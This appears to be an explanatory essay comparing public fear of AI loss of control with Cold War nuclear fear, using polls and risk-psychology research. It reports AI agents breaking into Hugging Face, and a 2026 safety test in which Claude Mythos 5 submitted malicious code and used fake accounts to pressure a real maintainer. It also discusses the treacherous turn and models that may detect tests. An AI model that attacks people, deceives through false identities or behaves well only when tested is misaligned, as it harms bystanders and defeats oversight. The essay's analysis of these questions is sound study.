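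Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the break-in may not fully explain people's reaction. Still, the result suggests that an event without victims can frighten people once they hear about it. It also shows how easily they can miss one. The newsletter Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* described a shift in AI policy circles after the attack and asked why it had made such an impression when little about it was new. Most of the people Engagious recruited had made no such shift because they had not heard about the attack.

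National surveys don't isolate the effect of the break-in. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, but much else happened in that time. The September polls came after both the break-in and the researchers' warnings.

The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island also killed nobody outright, yet people afterwards rated another nuclear disaster as more likely. One difference is that the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, so families had to decide whether to go, while hardly anyone had to decide anything because of Hugging Face.

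### Is a clean record reassuring?

A sceptic can conclude more simply from the lack of victims that the danger is small. This is reasonable, because years without a catastrophe are more likely if the risk is low than if it is high. Every quiet year should therefore make people somewhat less worried.

How much less depends on the length of the record, and nuclear war is a useful test because no war between nuclear-armed great powers has happened either. If the chance of such a war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had the bomb since 1949, so n is 77.

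| Assumed yearly risk of war | Chance of 77 years without war | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |

The years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3 percent. But they favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only two to one, and the difference between those two risks matters enormously to anyone born today. So a long record without catastrophe is still compatible with a risk high enough to dread.

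The record for advanced AI is far shorter. Agents that can carry out long tasks on their own have existed for only a couple of years, and even a 10 percent yearly risk would leave an 81 percent chance of two years without disaster. The assumption of a constant risk is also weaker for AI, because the systems keep getting more capable, and the good behaviour of a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave.

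A stronger version of the sceptic's argument is that dangerous technologies usually kill a few people before they kill many, as aircraft and chemical plants did, so if AI agents tend to escape control, there should have been small accidents by now. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument because it was such an accident, in which agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. It doesn't defeat the argument, because it didn't show that the agents could kill anyone.

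People who fear extinction have a different reply. A catastrophe that kills everybody leaves nobody to record it, so anyone who looks for an earlier case will find none, however great the danger was. This is a good answer to someone who demands an earlier case before taking the danger seriously, but the lack of one is still some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. He couldn't wonder why if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they never meant to. The reply also works only for outcomes with no survivors. If people lost power to AI systems but survived, those who noticed the loss could still record it.

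A large nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, so this reply does little to explain away the absence of one since 1949. The sceptic's argument should therefore work best for nuclear war, yet people still rank nuclear war well above AI as a cause of extinction. They have other evidence. The deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city, although they reveal very little about how likely a war is. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, gave people some reason to think that AI agents will slip out of control again, but no idea how many people that could kill.

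## Does a useful technology frighten people less?

In the week that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, millions of people were using the company's chatbot for homework, recipes and awkward emails, whereas the public never had an everyday use for the hydrogen bomb.

Psychologists have claimed that people who learn that a technology is useful tend to conclude that it is also safer, even when nobody has told them anything about its safety. This is more surprising than people putting up with more danger from something useful, as a driver may who knows the accident figures but still thinks a car worth having.

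### One feeling, two judgements

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic showed in 1994 that the riskier people thought something was, the less beneficial they thought it, and that both judgements were linked to how good or bad they felt about it in general. Yet usefulness and danger often go together, as they do in chemotherapy and chainsaws. People soon give up things that are dangerous and useless, so among the technologies that remain, high risks should, if anything, go with high benefits.

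In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson called this the affect heuristic. In their account, people judge both a thing's risks and its benefits from a single overall feeling about it. When the researchers gave participants little time to answer, the inverse relationship became stronger, as expected if people in a hurry rely more on feeling.

They also gave people short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology's benefits were large tended to rate its risks lower, even though the passage did not mention risks. Similarly, people who read that the risks were low tended to think the benefits were greater.

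Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with larger samples and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, passages that played down a technology's benefits did not make people think it riskier. If that holds for AI, companies can make it seem safer by promoting its benefits, but critics who dispute those benefits won't make people think it more dangerous.

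A reader could also reach the same judgement by reasoning, for instance, that engineers might take more care over an important product or that governments might ban a dangerous one. The result with hurried participants makes feeling the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out reasoning. The participants also rated risk rather than their own fear, and the two can differ, as they do with the dread factor.

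### Bombs, X-rays and reactors

Nuclear technology is a test case because governments promoted one use of it as a blessing while building up another as a threat. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium to a common stock for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Less than three months later, ash from the Bikini test fell on the *Lucky Dragon*.

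Most Americans seem to have accepted the distinction between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Few people campaigned against power stations while SANE was campaigning against fallout. In polls from the mid-1970s, most Americans still favoured building more reactors. Opposition grew after Three Mile Island in 1979, and again after Chernobyl in 1986.

This delay fits the affect heuristic, but there are simpler explanations. Reactors, unlike bombs, are not designed to kill people. The United States also had few commercial reactors before the late 1960s, so most people had none nearby to worry about.

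X-rays make a better comparison, because they too expose people to radiation in peacetime. In Slovic's research, people generally judged medical X-rays very useful and not very risky, and nuclear power the reverse. The League of Women Voters members who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty hazards did so before Three Mile Island. A benefit probably has to be noticeable to make a technology seem safer. Reactors produce about a fifth of American electricity, but people at home can't tell whether their power came from uranium or coal, whereas a patient with a broken wrist can see what an X-ray is for. AI's benefits are also easy to notice, since someone who asks a chatbot a question knows where the answer came from.

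Once people have a bad feeling about a technology, a real benefit may not overcome it. *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, by Dove and Clark, describes a 2019 study in which Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and colleagues asked more than 1,200 Americans to design an electricity supply that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Half saw the names of the power sources. The others saw how much environmental and accident risk each source posed, but not its name. Everyone saw how many people each source's worst accident had killed.

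People who saw the word "nuclear" chose less of this low-carbon electricity than people who were offered it without the name. The researchers estimate that dread reduced the amount of nuclear generation people chose for 2050 by 40 percent. They may be attributing too much to dread, because the name also conveys things that the death figures leave out, such as long-lived waste and the link to weapons, and people can object to these without being frightened.

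### How people weigh AI

The most detailed figures on AI come from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,100 adults in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each person rated fifteen statements chosen at random for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

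Statements that people rated as riskier tended to get lower ratings for usefulness, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none). This is weak evidence for the affect heuristic, because some of the statements describe things that really are both dangerous and useless, such as the destruction of humanity.

Comparing people is more informative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the same Germans with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The link was weaker among the experts, at −0.30. *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar correlation, −0.31, between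 the social risk and the social value that people saw in AI. Its sample was 290 mostly young people, many of them from Poland, Portugal, Italy and Britain.

The German team then estimated how much each judgement counted towards a person's overall rating of AI, using the formula

value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit).

The last two rows of the table come from a much smaller comparison, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*.

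| Who answered | Risk weight | Benefit weight |
|---|---|---|
| German public (1,100) | −0.36 | +0.70 |
| Academic AI experts (119) | −0.20 | +0.62 |
| Germans, convenience sample (52) | −0.34 | +0.72 |
| Chinese, convenience sample (60) | −0.46 | +0.48 |

If two members of the German public see the same risk in AI, but one rates its benefits 20 points higher, she will tend to rate its overall value about 14 points higher. To cancel that out, she would have to rate its risk almost 40 points higher. An expert would have to rate the risk more than 60 points higher to offset the same 20-point difference in benefits.

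Because of how the questions were worded, these weights exaggerate how much AI's usefulness protects against worry. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing, so usefulness was bound to predict the overall rating well. The overall rating also doesn't measure fear. In the Chinese sample, risk counted for almost as much as benefit, although sixty people can't represent China.

The ratings of single statements are more informative about loss of control. Roughly 230 members of the public but only about 25 experts rated each statement.

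| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood (public) | Likelihood (experts) | Risk (public) | Value (public) | Value (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | −46 | −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | −43 | −81 |
| supervises our private life | +56 | +61 | +67 | −51 | −67 |

The German public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts thought it unlikely. Yet the public rated the destruction of humanity about as negatively as having AI supervise their private lives, and the difference could be due to chance. They can't have rated extinction less negatively because it seemed unlikely, since the question asked them to assume it had happened. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick emotional reactions rather than careful thought. If so, the end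 of humanity produced a surprisingly mild reaction, as one would expect if people can think about extinction without feeling much.

### Users and non-users

If usefulness makes AI less frightening, the people who use it most should fear it least. Survey results conflict. In April 2023 YouGov found that frequent users were much more worried about extinction than people who never used AI. Chapman University's 2026 survey of 1,221 American adults found heavy users less afraid, according to a Japanese report on the results, カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). Google also reports that users are calmer, based on an international survey, but it has an obvious interest in the answer.

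| Survey | What people said | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 63% (somewhat or very often) | 37% |
| Chapman, April 2026 | Afraid of AI harming politics | 46% (weekly) | 55% |
| Google | Concerned rather than excited about AI | 14% ("a lot") | 71% |

The first two surveys covered different fears, and someone who isn't worried about chatbots in an election can still think a future system might kill everyone. Google also made people choose between excitement and concern, which can make slight leanings show up as a large gap in the results.

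Age can explain only part of the 26-point gap between frequent users and non-users. Frequent users in 2023 were probably younger, and younger Americans were more worried about extinction by AI. But even if every frequent user had been under 30 and every non-user over 65, age would have produced a gap of only 30 points, and the real groups were surely much more mixed. A general tendency to worry doesn't explain the gap, since 70 percent of frequent users were concerned about nuclear weapons, compared with 69 percent of non-users. Frequent users may have been following the news about AI more closely, and the poll came soon after more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a pause in development.

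Age might also help to reconcile the two results. Older Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey saw more risk in AI as a whole, while older Americans were less worried about extinction. If older Americans also see more risk in AI as a whole, a young group of users would worry more about extinction and less about AI in general, even if using AI had changed nobody's mind.

The word "user" also changed its meaning in those three years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and February 2026, although the wording of the question changed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that by May 2026, 65 percent of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the past week. In early 2023, someone who had never used AI might simply not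 have got round to it. By 2026, many of those who still avoided it probably did so because they disliked or distrusted it. If so, users would be less afraid than non-users because fearful people avoid AI, rather than because using it makes people less afraid.

Chapman's researchers say they cannot tell whether using AI made people less afraid. No one can check whether Chapman's heavy users were calmer in earlier years, because the survey had no separate questions on fears of AI until 2026 (Ayhan, *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*). In a survey by Gallup and Microsoft in 37 countries, people who used AI often generally trusted it more and worried less, but Gallup also does not know which caused the other (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In the United States, unlike most of the countries, negative feelings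 about AI outweighed positive ones.

Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI, suggests that fear may fall as more people use the technology, but so far it hasn't. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. In June 2026 it was still 52 percent, even though more people were using AI. Either using AI doesn't calm people much, or something else has frightened them about as much as using it has calmed them.

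People could also draw different lessons about AI's dangers from using it. Someone who watches a chatbot write a working program in a minute has some reason to take Harris's warnings more seriously, but a user who sees it invent a train timetable may find the idea of a takeover ridiculous. Researchers could test the effect of use better by giving chatbots to a random selection of non-users for a few months and asking them about loss of control before and after.

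### Hope and fear together

An obvious objection to the affect heuristic is that many people think AI is both wonderful and dangerous. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 42 percent of adults were equally concerned and excited, 34 percent were mostly concerned, and 16 percent were mostly excited. In a survey of almost 52,000 Americans for Anthropic, people's greatest hope for AI was that it would cure diseases, and their greatest fear was losing jobs (The Decoder, *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*). Germans welcomed the idea of AI improving their health but also expected people to lose control of it.

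The objection is right about a strict version of the theory, in which one feeling determines everything, but the evidence never supported that version. Even the German public's correlation of −0.64 between perceived risk and perceived benefit leaves almost 60 percent of the variation in perceived benefit unexplained. People may also be thinking of different machines, such as a program that reads scans and a future system that nobody can switch off. The same application can also seem both useful and risky. Germans rated medical diagnosis as the most useful item on the list, while Gabbiadini and colleagues found that people considered medical applications such as assisted surgery the riskiest uses of AI.

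Usefulness may therefore affect how often people think about losing control of AI more than what they believe about it. Many people experience AI's benefits several times a day, but think about losing control of it when they read an alarming article or answer a pollster's question. Similarly, Rainie and Anderson found that most users were generally positive about what AI had done for them, but that 64 percent of Americans agreed it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

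### The bomb's benefit

Defenders of the bomb also claimed a benefit. They argued that it prevented a third world war, because neither side would start a war that would bring its own destruction. Boyer counts this theory of deterrence among the things that reassured Americans after 1963. Some soldiers saw a more personal benefit. Paul Fussell, who had expected to take part in the invasion of Japan as a young infantry officer, later published an essay called "Thank God for the Atom Bomb".

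But for most people the benefit of the bomb was that a war did not happen. Nobody can see that war, or be sure that the bomb prevented it. Deterrence also works only if the weapon is frightening, so anyone who explains the benefit has to mention the danger. Someone can recommend a chatbot to a friend without mentioning any danger.

The bomb would also have been easier to give up than AI. If governments had abolished it in 1960, few voters would have missed it at work, whereas people who depend on AI might resist limits on it even if it frightens them. A YouGov poll in April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development showed little sign of this. Frequent AI users were more likely than other Americans to oppose the pause, but they were also at least as likely to support it, because far fewer of them were unsure. However, the pause was easy to support because they could have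 kept the tools they already had.

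## Is a machine agent more or less frightening than an enemy state?

Americans who feared the bomb were mostly afraid of what the Soviet government might do with it. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent pursues goals, makes plans and works around obstacles. If people are most afraid of things that seem to intend to harm them, advanced AI should frighten them more than a missile in a silo.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people respond more strongly to threats somebody intends in an essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, which appears in full in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He was explaining why people weren't more alarmed about global warming. The human brain, he wrote, evolved to respond to threats with four features: somebody intends them, they offend people's morals, they are near in time, and they come suddenly. Gilbert argued that global warming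 has none of these. It "lacks a mustache", he wrote, and if a brutal dictator had caused it, fighting it would be the nation's top priority.

Gilbert's main example was that people worry more about anthrax, which kills roughly nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills at least a quarter of a million. He thought this was because people spread anthrax on purpose. But anthrax was also less familiar than the flu, so the example can't isolate the effect of intention. Gilbert cited no experiments, and he says the answers came to him quickly once the editor had asked.

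Nuclear war has at least three of Gilbert's features. A leader orders it, most people find the killing of whole cities repugnant, and missiles arrive in about half an hour. How near it seemed varied from year to year. Loss of control over AI may be gradual. Gilbert describes a refrigerator whose hum rises so slowly over several weeks that nobody notices, and people could lose control of AI agents in much the same way. AI might seem a more intentional threat than the bomb, but only if people think a machine can have intentions.

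### The enemy behind the bomb

In 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner travelled in the Soviet Union and talked to people there in Russian. He reported the next year that their picture of America was a "mirror image" of the American picture of them. People on each side believed the other side's government was the aggressor, deceived its own citizens and could not be trusted. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave American students descriptions of actions both governments had taken, such as putting missile bases near the other's borders. The students approved of these actions more when told the United States had taken them.

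In *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, Frank (1986) argued that groups in conflict always see each other as "warlike, cruel, and treacherous". Each side explains its own weapons as a regrettable necessity and the enemy's as a product of the enemy's character. Each side then arms against the other and becomes more dangerous, which seems to confirm the other's view of it.

Sometimes one side really is the aggressor, though the mirror-image comparison suggests that both sides are equally mistaken. Frank accepts that the enemy image was accurate for societies that glorified conquest, from the Assyrians to the Nazis. Baroch (1982), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned American arms negotiators against a "mirror image fallacy" and urged them to understand the nature of the Soviet Union better.

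People could distrust the Soviet Union without fearing the bomb. Eberhart (1947) described surveys from the summer of 1946 in which hardly anyone expressed consistently favourable views of Russia. Yet half the respondents said they weren't at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. The Soviets had no bomb yet, but most people who gave an estimate expected other countries to build one fairly soon. Only one in seven of the unworried denied there was a threat. The others mostly said they couldn't do anything about it, were too busy, or thought worrying was the government's job.

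Later polls can be used to trace how Americans saw the enemy over time. Smith's *The Polls* collected surveys in which Americans rated the Soviet Union on a scale from plus 5 to minus 5.

| Date | Unfavourable ratings of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| September 1954 | 91% |
| December 1956 | 86% |
| December 1966 | 63% |
| July 1973 | 30% |
| June 1976 | 58% |
| January 1980 | 73% |
| March 1982 | 61% |

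Having an enemy was evidently not enough to sustain nuclear dread. Far fewer Americans expected a world war in 1959 than in 1953, although dislike of the Soviet Union had barely softened by the end of 1956. Nearly two thirds of Americans still disliked it in late 1966, during the long calm after the test ban treaty.

Beliefs about the enemy's intentions may have mattered more than its weapons. In a poll in the autumn of 1979, 18 percent of Americans thought that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world and would risk a major war to do it. By February 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, 39 percent thought so, although the Soviet arsenal was much the same.

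Fear of the Soviets and fear of the bomb also led people to want different things. The share of Americans who thought the country was spending too little on defence rose from 29 percent in 1978 to 60 percent in March 1980, then fell to 31 percent by 1982. The capture of American hostages in Iran probably contributed to the rise. Fear of the bomb, however, made people want fewer weapons. Fiske reports that 77 percent supported a nuclear freeze by both sides, but that the typical American opposed a freeze by the United States alone. Nincic, in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, argues that the public usually wanted both toughness and conciliation, and worried most about whichever one the government was neglecting.

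By Reagan's first term, some pollsters thought the Soviet Union seemed much less threatening to Americans. TIME's *Americans feel anxiety, but little antagonism toward the Soviets* reported a poll in which many people had reservations about Reagan's policies towards Moscow. *Public mood*, an analysis of surveys before the 1984 election, concluded that most Americans opposed communism but no longer saw the Soviets in black and white terms. This is hard to reconcile with the 61 percent who rated the Soviet Union unfavourably in 1982. *Trends and Patterns in Americans' Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union* (1989) offers one explanation by questioning how deep or salient the hostility in such polls was. People may have thought about the Soviet enemy, as they did about nuclear war, mainly when a pollster asked.

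### What kind of mind people see in a machine

Nobody doubted that the Soviet leaders had minds. To find out how people judge less obvious cases, Gray, Gray and Wegner surveyed roughly 2,000 volunteers for *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). The volunteers compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one ability or judgement, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain.

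Factor analysis reduced eighteen mental abilities to two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control, memory and thought. People rated God high in agency but low in experience. A superintelligent machine would belong in roughly the same place if its critics are right.

Agency and experience have different moral consequences. People thought a character would deserve more punishment for causing a death if it seemed to have more agency (a correlation of 0.82), and they would find harming it more painful if it seemed to have more experience (0.85). Someone could therefore blame a machine without feeling sympathy for it.

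Most people see little of either capacity in current AI systems. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults to rate fourteen AI systems and twelve other things on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, got the highest agency rating of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken's.

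Ratings of responsibility were higher. Participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but less responsible than a corporation or an adult human. They gave Cicero relatively little responsibility, even though they rated it the best planner of the fourteen. A car can run somebody over, so participants may have been thinking more about the damage a machine could do than about its mind.

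These ratings predate agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, so people might now see more agency in AI. Perceptions can shift quickly. In an earlier experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing its replies to three short prompts. But if most people still rank a chatbot's ability to plan near that of farm animals, they have little reason to fear it as they feared the Kremlin.

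In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that machines unnerved people more when they seemed able to feel than when they seemed able to plan. By age nine, children find robots more or less scary depending on whether they think the robots have a humanlike mind, according to *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024). But a machine would need the ability to plan, not feelings, to take over. People may therefore be more uneasy about a lifelike robot that can barely climb stairs than about a faceless program that can run a company's computers.

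### Harm without hatred

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument for fearing a machine that has no feelings about people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and no system can reach its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. A capable system with almost any wrong goal would therefore have reasons to gather resources and resist correction. It could harm people because they were in its way, as builders harm ants.

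This seems to leave the danger without Gilbert's moustached villain, but people can see harm as intentional even when no hatred is behind it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme, knowing it will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about that and only wants profit. Eighty-two percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and he cared just as little, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. People might judge an indifferent machine as they judged the harmful chairman, though probably less strongly. In a study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people blamed a robot for choosing a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater, but less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same choice.

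Nuclear war would not need much hatred either. Frank points out that soldiers who obey orders and never see their targets do most of the killing in modern war. A missile crew could destroy Minneapolis without disliking anybody there. But people could still trace the order back to government leaders they could picture, who had a reason for giving it.

An indifferent machine may be worse than a hostile state. Some Americans who were calm about the atomic bomb in 1946 told interviewers that nobody would dare start a war when the other side might use it. They were relying on the enemy's wish to survive. Governments can threaten, bribe or bargain with an enemy who has cities to lose, but it is not clear what they could threaten an AI system with once it had spread copies of itself. This fear takes several steps of reasoning, however, whereas Nikita Khrushchev could alarm Americans by telling Western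 ambassadors "We will bury you".

### Why good behaviour proves little

Bostrom explains why chatbots' usual politeness and helpfulness might not count in their favour. If a system revealed aims its makers didn't intend, people might still be able to retrain it or shut it down. A system that had such aims and understood this risk would cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

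Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new system has the wrong aims. She runs 100 tests, and it behaves well in all of them, as a system with the right aims always would. If a system with the wrong aims would misbehave in 5 percent of tests, its chance of passing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The probability that this one has the wrong aims is then

(0.2 × 0.006) ÷ (0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0015,

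or roughly one in 700. That would be very reassuring. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well on purpose will pass every time. The 0.006 becomes 1, and the answer is 0.2, exactly where she started.

Critics can object that this makes the fear impossible to test, because bad behaviour is taken as evidence that AI is dangerous but good behaviour is not taken as evidence that it is safe. Cold War views of the enemy had the same defect. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, interpreted even friendly Soviet moves as signs of weakness or trickery. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

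The objection is a good one against anybody who treats politeness as a sign of guilt, but the argument claims less than that. It applies only to systems that can recognise a test and keep up a pretence, and it concerns only one kind of evidence. Researchers can also examine a system's internal workings, or check whether it behaves worse when it seems to think nobody is watching. And if wrong aims were common, some systems should act on them before they were good enough at hiding it, so a long run of increasingly capable systems without any such clumsy attempts would be a reason to worry less.

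The treacherous turn is also hard to fear because a chatbot that will later turn on people may seem just as helpful as one that won't. Americans could see the Soviet threat on the news, where Soviet leaders made hostile speeches and paraded missiles through Moscow.

### The maintainer and the fake accounts

In July 2026 an AI model behaved in a way that looked more like malice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted.

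The researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked at least as often as before. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful.

Most people would call a person who did this malicious, or at least callous. He would have known that the target was real, been able to say why the attack was wrong, and invented false identities to carry it out. Anthropic's own assessment described the model's conduct in moral terms, as "a severe form of dishonesty". But nothing in these accounts suggests the model wanted to hurt the maintainer, who seems to have been an obstacle. It was also taking a hacking test, and may have treated attacking as its job, much as a missile crew might. Knobe's chairman experiment suggests that many people would still see the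 harm as intentional.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also more often described the scenario as a test. They may have learned to behave better, or to detect tests. An engineer who takes Bostrom's argument seriously can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

### Robots, HAL and Skynet

Fiction has had machine enemies for over a century. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a scientist makes some of the factory's robots more like people, and the robots then revolt and kill almost everyone. The robots gain something like feelings before they become dangerous, which suits audiences who are more disturbed by a machine with feelings than by one that plans. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), murders astronauts but speaks as courteously as when it plays chess with them, and is closer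 to what Bostrom has in mind.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, think Skynet, the most famous of these machines, has made people worry too much. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a military AI that becomes self-aware in August 1997 and launches nuclear missiles at Russia. The best-known AI catastrophe in fiction is therefore a nuclear war, so the filmmakers could use existing images of nuclear war instead of inventing new ones for AI.

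Agar and Vilaça borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as superhuman. They compare dangers to endangered animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, just as Skynet attracts worry that climate change does not. They also rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry", so fearing Skynet more leaves less worry for other dangers. They argue that people should move their worry from one danger to another because of a new scientific finding, not because of a film with appealing actors.

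Agar and Vilaça's distinction between evidence and entertainment is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much. They say they have not estimated how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say how much worry would be right. They also don't measure how much people worry. The polls of 2024 and 2025 count against their claim, because AI ranked well behind climate change as a likely cause of extinction and few people thought of it unprompted, so Skynet's charisma, if it has any, had not made the risk very salient by then.

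One of their reassurances is also weaker now. They thought language models were unlikely to obtain nuclear launch codes because nobody posts the codes on the websites that OpenAI uses for training. The codes are surely still out of reach, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got private data by breaking into servers, so they didn't need to have seen it in training.

Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, probably helps people to recognise the danger of advanced AI but also gives them a reason to dismiss it. Agar and Vilaça remark that few people who hear a warning about Skynet need to ask what it is. But people who know Skynet from a film can also treat the warning as fiction. Cold War Americans had plenty of spy thrillers with Soviet villains, but they still knew that the Soviet Union was real.

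### Whom people blame

Most Americans in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. To them, AI still resembled the bomb, a dangerous thing that someone could use. This fits the low ratings of machine agency, but a third worried more about the agents, a large minority for a threat that most people knew only from films a few years earlier.

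AI companies are an obvious candidate for the enemy. In the same poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, and another 29 percent did not have much. The leaders are identifiable people with an easily understood motive. Blaming them is reasonable, since they decide what to build and when to release it. Ladak and colleagues worry that people who hold a machine responsible may excuse its developers.

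Still, even people who distrust OpenAI rarely think it wants to kill them, which makes it a different kind of enemy from the Soviet Union. People tend to be angry with a company rather than terrified of it, and anger leads to lawsuits and regulation. Distrust can even reduce fear of losing control of AI, because much of the public heard about that danger from AI executives, and a person who thinks they lie about everything may assume they are lying about this too. Nuclear protesters also looked for someone to blame at home. Fiske reports that antinuclear activists in the 1980s blamed governments for creating the risk of war and thought citizens had a duty to prevent it.

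China is the closest match to the old enemy, and Quinnipiac University Poll described the AI debate as taking place while the United States and China race to develop the technology. But seeing China as the enemy gives Americans a reason to fear *Chinese* AI, which could make American AI look like protection. If people in both countries reason this way, each country's progress becomes the other's excuse to hurry, as in the arms race that Frank described. Neither government would gain from a system that escaped everyone's control, but that is hard to keep in mind during a race.

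Enemy images can also change faster than the weapons do. In polls Frank cites, about 75 percent of Americans saw China as a hostile power in 1976, and six years later the same share saw it as friendly or a close ally. Psychologists for Social Responsibility's *Enemy Images* cites a 2003 Gallup poll in which 75 percent said Russia's government was not evil, although Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" twenty years earlier and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

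So far, rivalry with China has not made most Americans want faster AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In March 1980, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, 60 percent wanted to spend more on defence. If a comparable shock made Americans more frightened of China, they might just as quickly become less willing to slow AI development.

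## Can stories and simulations replace a missing event?

Nobody has seen a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city whose country can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. To imagine a nuclear exchange, with hundreds of warheads landing within an hour and years of hunger afterwards, people in the Cold War relied on novelists, film-makers and official planners. If fiction could make that war frightening, it might also make a loss of control over AI frightening.

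The best evidence comes from one American television film. The network announced the date in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast.

### The end of the world on ABC

On 20 November 1983, ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Brandon Stoddard, the executive who had the idea, thought Americans had pushed their fear to the back of their minds. In PBS's *Television Event*, a documentary about the film, he recalls wondering, "How do you bring this forward".

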